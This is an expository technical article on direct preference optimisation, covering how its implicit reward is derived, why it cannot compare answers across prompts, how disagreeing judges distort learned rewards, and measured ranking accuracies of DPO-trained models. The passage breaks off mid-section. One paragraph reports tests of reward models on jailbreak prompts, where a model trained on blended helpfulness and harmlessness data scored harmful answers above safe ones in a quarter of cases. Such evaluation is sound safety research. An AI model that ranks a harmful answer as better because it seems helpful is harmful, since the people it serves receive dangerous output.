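# DPO's implicit reward as a utility estimate, and its accuracy against explicit reward models out of distribution

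## What are DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a judge has marked the preferred answer. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to get high scores, whereas DPO trains the language model without the separate scoring model. Developers adopted DPO quickly, and *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

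The subtitle of the 2023 DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is meant literally. Comparing the probabilities that a DPO-trained model and the model it started from give to an answer produces a score for that answer, called the implicit reward. Economists and decision theorists call a number that represents someone's preferences a utility, and the implicit reward can be read as an estimate of one, measuring how good the people who judged the training pairs would consider an answer. Whether that reading is justified depends partly on what a utility can represent in principle. It also depends on how well the implicit reward performs, especially on prompts and answers unlike the training data, compared with an explicit reward model, which is trained only to score answers.

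### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Judges find comparing answers easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still have no trouble saying which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets, a strong language model does the rating rather than a person. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets at the time either had one rater per pair or gave only the overall verdict, so a narrow majority and a unanimous vote can look identical.

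Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward r(x, y), which is a single number, and makes the probability of preferring one answer the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

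Equal rewards mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

The reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one is the reward margin. To fit rewards to data, one looks for the r that makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all pairs. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) A pair with a margin of zero costs 0.69. A margin of 3 in the right direction costs only 0.05, while a margin of 3 in the wrong direction costs 3.05. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and he is frank that its appeal is convenience. Real labels also reflect tired raters, unclear instructions and plain disagreement about values, and the Bradley–Terry model treats all of that as noise around one scale.

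### The explicit reward model and its use in RLHF

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced*, describe the usual design of an explicit reward model: a language model with an added linear layer that outputs one score for a prompt and answer. To see what this involves, recall that a language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position its network condenses everything so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation. In ordinary use a final matrix then converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The builder of a reward model puts a single vector u in the place of that matrix, and the reward is the dot product of u with the hidden representation h(x, y) of the whole prompt and answer:

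r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Training with the logistic loss adjusts both u and the network underneath it.

RLHF then puts these scores to work. It begins from a reference model, π_ref, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives to the answer y after the prompt x. RLHF trains π, which starts as a copy of π_ref, to maximise

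(average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises π for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The positive coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

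The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers. Its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those, and unconstrained optimisation will lead to answers that it scores too highly. Even with the penalty, the procedure is laborious. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the language model slightly, and they have to keep the reward model, the sampling and the updates all working.

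### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and that one can rearrange this solution to express the reward in terms of the model.

Start with the forward direction: given a reward r, which model is best? Fix a prompt x. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the problem into minimising the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

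Now define two quantities:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in π_opt add up to one. Lambert writes out each line of the algebra that follows, and the upshot is that the average to be minimised equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Nothing in log Z(x) depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best possible model is π_opt itself. (Zhao gets the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier.)

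The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. As β grows very large, the optimal model approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answers among those the reference model could give.

As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different answers of exactly 100 tokens. But take the logarithm of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward:

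r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This is the inversion. It expresses the reward through the model that is optimal for it, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. And the Bradley–Terry model only ever asks for the difference between two rewards *for the same prompt*. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it drops out when one subtracts:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π_opt(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))

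What remains is to replace π_opt with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and to put the difference into the logistic loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

averaged over the training pairs. The incomputable sum has gone, and so have the sampling and the separate reward model. Each pair requires just four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The expression that appears twice inside the loss is the implicit reward:

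implicit reward(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

DPO's implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the inverted formula without the β log Z(x) term. Dropping this term is harmless when comparing answers to the same prompt, but it matters a good deal when using the reward as a utility estimate.

If π_θ were the optimum of the RLHF objective for the judges' true reward, its implicit reward would reproduce every true reward margin exactly. In practice, π_θ is trained for a limited number of gradient steps on a limited number of preference pairs, so how it will score unseen answers can't be derived and has to be tested experimentally.

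### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The preferred answer explains how air scatters sunlight, and the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the sea. A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With invented but unremarkable values, and with β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the calculation looks like this:

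| Answer | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a preference probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%, and the pair's loss is 0.47. Before training, π_θ and π_ref were the same model, so both implicit rewards were zero, the implied probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69. Every pair in DPO starts at these values, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two answers.

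The next gradient step will raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This update is weighted by β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, here 38%, so the weight shrinks as the margin widens.

The implied probability also depends on β. Lin and colleagues trained their DPO models with β = 0.03, and at that value the same four log-probabilities would give a margin of 0.15 and a preference probability of only 54%. A 90% preference requires a margin of about 2.2, so the two log-probability changes must differ by 22 at β = 0.1 and by 73 at β = 0.03. Although β is only a multiplier in the DPO loss, a small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the loss becomes small, just as a weaker penalty on that movement does in RLHF.

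### Same data, same loss, different read-out

Both kinds of reward go into the same loss, −log σ(reward margin). An explicit reward model that gave the scattering answer 1.3 and the sea answer 0.8 would have a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, as in the table. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit and explicit reward models can learn from the same pairs, with the same loss, starting from the same language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

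An explicit reward model computes one score from its hidden representation of the complete prompt and answer, so the answer's tokens affect the score only through that representation. DPO's implicit reward adds up a separate contribution from each token of the answer. At each position, the DPO-trained model converts its hidden representation into probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the calculation takes the log probability of the token that actually comes next in the answer. The reward is β times the difference between the sum of these log probabilities and the corresponding sum for the reference model.

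Scoring a new answer with the implicit reward requires running both the DPO-trained model and the reference model, while scoring it with an explicit reward model requires only that model. Unlike the explicit reward model, the DPO-trained model can also write answers, and Razin and colleagues note that raising the implicit reward of an answer necessarily raises the probability that the model will produce it. Any language model, whether or not it was trained with DPO, defines an implicit reward relative to any reference model, but there is little reason to expect that reward to be good unless something in training has made it so.

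A newer kind of explicit reward model has no linear layer. It prompts the language model to judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues count this as an explicit reward too.

Researchers mostly compare rewards by counting the pairs of answers each one orders correctly. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, whether implicit or explicit. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the language model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability.

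The two measures can give different results for the same pair, as they do in the worked example. The scattering answer has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the trained model gives the sea answer a log-probability of −38 and the scattering answer −40, which makes the sea answer about seven times as likely, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy. Under the reference model the sea answer was about 1,100 times as likely, so training narrowed the gap but did not reverse the order.

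Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive answers drawn from π_θ, not from the ratio of π_θ to π_ref. That is fair for predicting how the model will behave, but reward accuracy is the relevant measure for judging the implicit reward as a score. Length also affects ranking accuracy, since long answers tend to have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, and preferred answers are usually longer. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a version that corrects for length. Both measures ignore the size of the margin. A reward margin of 0.01 in favor of the right answer counts the same as a margin of 10, even though under the Bradley–Terry model the first implies almost even odds and the second near certainty.

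## What would make a learned reward a utility estimate?

A reward can order every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor estimate of utility. How much more it needs depends on what one wants to do with the numbers. Four demands, in rough order of strength, cover most of the uses:

1. Correct order: of two answers to the same prompt, the better one gets the higher reward. This is enough for picking the best of several candidates.
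2. Correct differences: the reward margin equals the log-odds of preference, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Anyone who weighs a small gain in quality against a cost needs this.
3. Comparable levels: an answer with a reward of 2 is better than an answer *to a different prompt* with a reward of 1. Averaging rewards over prompts relies on this, and so does throwing out every answer below a fixed score.
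4. Correct meaning: the numbers stand for how much people want each answer, and not merely for how a set of judges happened to choose.

Economists call a utility ordinal if only its order carries information and cardinal if its differences do too. Reward accuracy is an ordinal measure because it ignores the size of the margin. Measurement can show whether the margins of trained models match real preference frequencies. However, measurements on preference pairs cannot settle the problems of comparability and meaning.

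### The missing constant

Adding a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to a reward doesn't change the margin between two answers to the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) dropped out of the DPO loss. Even unlimited pairs of this kind would therefore leave c(x) undetermined. We could know every difference in reward between answers to the same prompt without knowing the absolute reward of any answer.

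*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and notes that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal language model in RLHF. This ambiguity is therefore harmless for training. But Zhao warns that the zero level of a reward trained on comparisons is arbitrary for each prompt, and that one should not interpret the raw score as an absolute utility.

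### How DPO fills it in

The implicit reward is a definite number for every answer, so something must fix the constant. That something is the rule that probabilities add up to one. Dividing the implicit reward by β and exponentiating gives π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Weight this ratio by the reference model's probabilities and sum over all answers:

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(implicit reward(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π(y | x) = 1

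The equation holds for every prompt and every model π, however well trained. The DPO paper presents it as the constraint that selects one reward from each equivalence class, and proves, under mild assumptions, that every class contains a reward of this form. DPO can therefore express any pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences, but its implicit reward cannot represent the answers to one prompt as better overall than the answers to another.

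When π is optimal for a true reward r, the implicit reward equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The DPO paper interprets β log Z(x) as the "soft value" of the reference model, a kind of average of r over the reference model's answers that lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. The implicit reward therefore measures how much better an answer is than what the reference model tends to give for that prompt.

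The average implicit reward follows directly from the definition. Over answers sampled from the reference model it is

β Σ_y π_ref(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and over answers sampled from the trained model it is

β Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A KL divergence is never negative, so whatever the model learned in training, the average implicit reward can't be above zero for the reference model's answers or below zero for the trained model's answers. A model trained with DPO on a dataset with all the preferred and rejected labels swapped would give terrible answers, but their average implicit reward would still be positive. Both averages measure how far training moved the model on that prompt, not how good the answers are.

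For the optimal model, that movement depends on how much the true reward varies over the reference model's answers. When the rewards vary little compared with β, both averages are close in size to Var(r)/(2β), where Var(r) is the variance of the true reward over those answers. A prompt whose answers range from good to awful produces large averages. If the answers all have the same reward, whether high or low, the optimal model equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero.

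An answer's implicit reward also cannot exceed −β log π_ref(y | x), because no probability exceeds one. Suppose the reference model already answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 when someone asks for the capital of France. With β = 1, training can raise that answer's implicit reward to at most 0.11, even though hardly any answer could be better. This ceiling matters less for longer texts, because each one is so improbable to begin with. With β = 0.1, a text whose log-probability under the reference model is −42 could have an implicit reward of up to 4.2.

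### Two prompts with the same scores

Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, with utilities 10 and 9 on prompt A and 1 and 0 on prompt B. The reference model gives each answer probability ½, β is 1, and DPO has found the exact optimum.

The optimal probabilities are proportional to e^10 and e^9 on prompt A, and to e^1 and e^0 on prompt B. The ratio is e in both cases, so both prompts have the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, and the same implicit rewards, log(0.73/0.5) and log(0.27/0.5).

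| Prompt | Utility | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| A | 9 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

Within each prompt, the implicit reward puts the answers in the right order, so reward accuracy is 100%, and the difference of exactly 1 is also right. But across prompts, the answer worth 9 scores below the answer worth 1. Someone who kept only the answers with a positive implicit reward would discard the second-best answer in the table and keep one of the two worst.

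The lost information is β log Z(x), which is 9.62 for prompt A and 0.62 for prompt B. Averaging the implicit reward doesn't recover this difference either, because on both prompts the average is −0.12 over the reference model's answers and 0.11 over the trained model's.

The scores also depend on the reference model. If it had given the better answer to prompt A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the implicit rewards for that prompt would be 0.07 and −0.93, even though the utilities and the judges' choices would be the same.

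### Explicit reward models have the problem too, but can escape it

An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has the same undetermined c(x). The loss doesn't set it, so its value depends on the network's initialization and training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered this problem when ensembling reward models. If each model has its own constant for a prompt, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. They added a small penalty on the square of the two rewards' sum, which pulls the midpoint of each training pair toward zero.

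That makes the models in an ensemble comparable with each other, but it doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. In the example above, the penalty would give both prompts rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, a convention no more informative than DPO's. The DPO paper mentions that earlier RLHF work also normalised rewards to average zero on each prompt, so developers have sometimes deliberately removed each prompt's overall reward level.

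Unlike DPO's implicit reward, an explicit reward model can learn the level if it is trained on data about it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as ratings of toxicity or factuality, do not have the undetermined constant. Comparisons across prompts would also work. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that theory does not require the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt. It argues that cross-prompt pairs can even improve the labels, because the two answers then tend to differ more in quality. It is unclear whether people can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as an explanation of the sky and a recipe for soup. With enough cross-prompt comparisons, the only undetermined constant would be a harmless one shared by the whole dataset.

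This solution does not work for DPO's implicit reward, because its normalisation holds whatever the data contain. With this reference model, no language model π could produce implicit rewards of 10 and 9 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on the other. To recover such rewards, one would have to estimate β log Z(x) separately and add it back.

### Noise and strength of preference

Setting the constant aside, do the differences in reward between answers to a single prompt at least measure how much people prefer one to another?

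Random-utility theory is the standard explanation of why choices are probabilistic. In this theory, a person has a fixed utility for each answer, but random errors shift the utilities at each judgement, and the person picks the answer with the higher shifted utility. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of rewards.

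If s is the scale of the errors, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((u(y₁) − u(y₂))/s)

This formula depends only on the ratio of utility to noise, so we can estimate only that ratio from the data. A utility gap of 1 with s = 0.5 and a gap of 4 with s = 2 both give an 88% preference and a reward margin of 2.

This would only be a choice of units if s were the same everywhere, and it plainly isn't. Suppose two answers differ by one glaring spelling mistake, and 99% of judges prefer the clean version. The log-odds are 4.6. Now suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, one of them dangerous, and the judges are not doctors. They might split 55 to 45, for log-odds of 0.2. A perfectly calibrated reward would give a margin 23 times as large for the spelling mistake. It would correctly predict what judges choose but be a very poor measure of what is at stake for them, because a large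 margin can mean either that people care a lot or that the difference is easy to see.

### Judges who disagree

So far we have assumed a single judge, or many judges with the same preferences. Real datasets pool labels from people who want different things, and when a language model supplies the labels, the preferences in the data are that model's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward does not receive as input. The identity of the judge is one case, and so are the labelling instructions and the random errors of the previous section. Their main theorem concerns a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Such a reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer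 wins against the alternatives. (The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.)

The Borda order agrees with the order of average utility, under mild conditions, if the hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution to every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers gave each option a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had utility a for everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards had utility 2a for half of the judges and 0 for the other half. The average utility is a in both cases, so the option at 0.9 should rank above the one at 0.7. But the Borda counts, calculated from the definition, are 0.5 for the option at 0.9 and 0.8 for the option at 0.7, which reverses their order. The learned rewards in the experiment closely followed the Borda counts.

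A second theorem shows that no deterministic method using only such comparisons, however many, can always recover even the order of average utilities. If "better" means better on average for the people concerned, a reward learned from mixed preferences can therefore fail the most basic of the four demands.

The same researchers found a practical example of this in a dataset of conversations with an assistant, where raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested explicit reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness pairs scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. One trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. Its single score blended the two criteria, so a sufficiently "helpful" answer could make up for being harmful.

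Disagreement among judges also undermines reading reward differences as log-odds of preference. Suppose half of the judges value three answers a, b and c at 8, 4 and 0 and choose by the Bradley–Terry model, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Then 74% prefer a to b and 74% prefer b to c, for log-odds of 1.05 each. Any single reward that matches both must put a above c by 2.1, which implies that 89% prefer a to c, but only 75% do. No reward function, implicit or explicit, has the correct differences here, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry judges does not in general follow the Bradley–Terry model.

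### When noise reveals intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is slightly annoying to the majority and extremely valuable to the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of users gain 10 from an answer that mentions the grant, compared with one that doesn't, and 80% lose 1. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant. The learned reward depends on how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility. If κ measures this sharpness, a user with utility gap d picks the grant answer with probability σ(κd).

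| How users choose | Share choosing the grant answer | Learned reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always the answer they like more | 20% | −1.39 |
| Bradley–Terry, κ = 1 | 42% | −0.34 |
| Bradley–Terry, κ = 0.1 | 53% | +0.105 |

Users who always choose what they like more produce the worst estimate. Their choices don't show how strong their preferences are, so the margin would be −1.39 even if the grant were worth 1,000 units of utility to the students who need it. The very noisy users produce the right sign, and dividing their margin by κ gives 1.05, close to the true 1.2. This is because the logistic function is nearly linear close to zero, so averaging probabilities there is nearly the same as averaging utilities. Further from zero the function flattens, and a strong preference counts for hardly more than a moderate one.

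Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this into general bounds. They assume that every user follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1 and a shared κ (they write it β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's β). The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user, and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

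(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

This is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 2.53 for κ = 5. At κ = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility, even with infinitely many users.

In outline, the proof uses two groups. A small minority gives utility 1 to one special answer and 0 to all others. The majority gives 0 to the special answer and the same tiny utility to each of the rest. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits exactly 50 to 50. The data then can't be used to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is higher by the factor above.

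In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, and both do worse than this floor. For large κ, their distortion is at least about κ, roughly twice the floor, even without a penalty for leaving the reference model. With a limit on the distance from the reference model, it can grow exponentially in κ. As the three-answer example showed, one score cannot match all the win rates of a mixed population, so the fit is best for the pairs that appear most often. If the reference model rarely gives the frequently compared answers, the choice is mainly among answers whose scores are badly off. The exponential growth requires this mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get without it.

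These are worst cases, and they assume that one person's utility of 0.5 equals another's. There is also a reasonable argument for giving less weight to the intensity of preferences, since catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Someone who holds this view may prefer a Borda ranking to an average of utilities, but could not then call the reward an estimate of average utility.

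Nash learning from human feedback, which fits no reward, does reach the floor. It looks for a distribution over answers that no permitted rival distribution beats on average in pairwise comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the approach to assistants that have some information about their users. Its algorithm learns different answer distributions for different users and, as the data grow, meets the same bound simultaneously within every group named in advance, including overlapping groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on distance permits that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the available information is unrelated to people's preferences, the same floor still applies.

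Brodkey and colleagues ran a small test of the method using people's ratings of only four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. They needed the ratings to compute the distortions because comparisons alone don't show how much anyone liked each coffee.

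## How often do DPO-trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

DPO-trained models rank the preferred answer higher about half the time on most preference datasets, and less often than that on some. Chen and colleagues found this in 2024 when they measured the ranking accuracy of fourteen open models, from the small GPT-2 to models with about 7 billion parameters. Four had gone through preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B with DPO, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with RLHF.

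The preferences in the six datasets came from very different sources. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. In Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the preferred Reddit comment in each pair has more upvotes despite being posted later. AlpacaFarm has votes from four people on each pair, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is machine-written, and in UltraFeedback GPT-4 ranked answers from four language models. The sixth dataset contains Stack Exchange answers ranked mainly by upvotes. The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

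The table compares Zephyr-7B-DPO with Zephyr-7B-SFT, the reference model its DPO training started from. The raw figures compare the probabilities of complete answers, and the normalised figures correct for length.

| Dataset | Chance | Normalised, before DPO | Normalised, after DPO | Raw, before DPO | Raw, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 50% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
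| SHP (test) | 50% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 50% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 50% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| UltraFeedback (exact order of four) | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Every accuracy in the table is below 60% except on the synthetic dataset, where even GPT-2 reaches 81.5% after normalisation. The two RLHF models do about as badly. DPO changed no accuracy in the table by more than 1.4 points, although the pairs for Zephyr's DPO training came from UltraFeedback.

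The UltraFeedback row shows very low accuracies on a much stricter test. Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model's probabilities put all four answers in the right order. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. A model that swaps the two worst answers gets five of the six pairs right but still scores zero on that example. Zephyr's normalised 3.5% is within sampling error of chance, while its raw 1.8% is clearly below chance.

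### Answer length

The main reason a model can do worse than chance seems to be that preferred answers are usually longer, and extra tokens lower an answer's probability. Suppose the preferred answer has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected answer has 40 tokens with an average of −1.1. The totals are −54 and −44, so the model gives the rejected answer a probability about 22,000 times as high, even though the preferred answer has the higher average log-probability per token.

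Length has such a large effect on SHP that always picking the *less* probable comment would identify the preferred one 77% of the time.

Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which in this example gives −0.9 and −1.1 and puts the pair in the right order. However, Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to sample answers from a length-normalised likelihood, so the corrected figure may be a poor guide to what the model will write. Normalising can also reverse the bias, so that longer answers tend to score higher, which helps whenever the preferred answer is the longer one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.59 between answer length and average log-likelihood for a DPO-trained model.

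### What a perfectly trained model would do

Some ranking errors would remain even if DPO worked perfectly. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues derived the ranking an ideally trained model would produce.

Let α be the share of raters who prefer y⁺ to y⁻. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward margin is the log-odds log(α/(1 − α)), and at the optimum of DPO or RLHF the implicit reward reproduces it:

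β log(π_opt(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) = log(α/(1 − α))

Dividing by β, exponentiating and moving the reference model to the right-hand side gives

π_opt(y⁺ | x)/π_opt(y⁻ | x) = [π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

The ideal model's odds of producing the preferred answer over the other equal the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The model ranks the pair correctly if its odds are above one. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset that it ranks correctly.

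In the earlier question about the blue sky, the reference model made the wrong answer about 1,100 times as likely as the right one. With β = 0.1, a 75% majority for the right answer multiplies its odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, so the ideal model makes it 54 times as likely as the wrong one. A 60% majority multiplies the odds by only 1.5^10, or 58, so the wrong answer remains 19 times as likely and the pair counts as an error. The two answers are equally likely when the majority is 67%. That threshold would be 55% at β = 0.03 and 99.9% at β = 1.

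In the 60% case, the implicit reward's margin is log 1.5, or 0.41, exactly what the raters' votes imply. A model can thus have a perfect implicit reward and still rank the preferred answer lower. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, proved a similar result for a related family of training objectives. At the optimum, the implicit reward never reverses the true order of the answers, but the model's own probabilities are guaranteed to follow that order only if β is small enough to overcome the reference model's errors.

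### The alignment gap

The formula requires α, which is calculated from individual votes. Most datasets don't publish these, so Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which does. They replaced unanimous votes with α = 0.999, since α = 1 would make the odds infinite. They didn't know which β was used to train every model, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the median and range.

| Model | Normalised, measured | Normalised, ideal: median (range) | Raw, measured | Raw, ideal: median (range) |
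|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

The alignment gap is the difference between the measured accuracy and the median ideal accuracy. It ranges from 19 points for Gemma with normalisation to 59 points for Llama 2 without it. For Zephyr, it is 44 points with normalisation and 57 without.

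The exact sizes warrant caution. With four votes and no ties, every pair splits either 3–1 or 4–0, for log-odds of 1.1 or 6.9. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote can reverse the reference model's ranking only if the two answers differ by less than 0.69 in log-probability. Zephyr's reference model ranks more than half of the pairs wrongly on raw probability, so an ideal of 90% would require most of those errors to be smaller than 0.69. That is hard to believe for whole answers, where differences of 10 or more are common. The normalised ideals are also doubtful because the formula holds for the probabilities of complete answers, and no longer describes the true optimum when length-normalised ones replace them.

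Near-perfect ideal accuracy is much more plausible at small β, since at β = 0.01 a 3–1 vote outweighs a log-probability difference of 110. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy is therefore very probably large, but it has several possible causes. The ideal model learns from the true vote shares on the test pairs, whereas the released models were trained on other data, usually with one verdict per pair. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of α. If 70% of all people prefer an answer, four random raters will unanimously choose it 24% of the time, and the calculation will then treat a moderate preference as near-certain. Chen and colleagues investigate another possible cause, incomplete training. Lowering the DPO loss often leaves the reference model's ranking unchanged.

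### Why the implicit reward can pass where the model fails

All of these measurements concern the model's own probabilities. The connection to the implicit reward follows from its definition:

β log π_θ(y | x) = implicit reward(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x)

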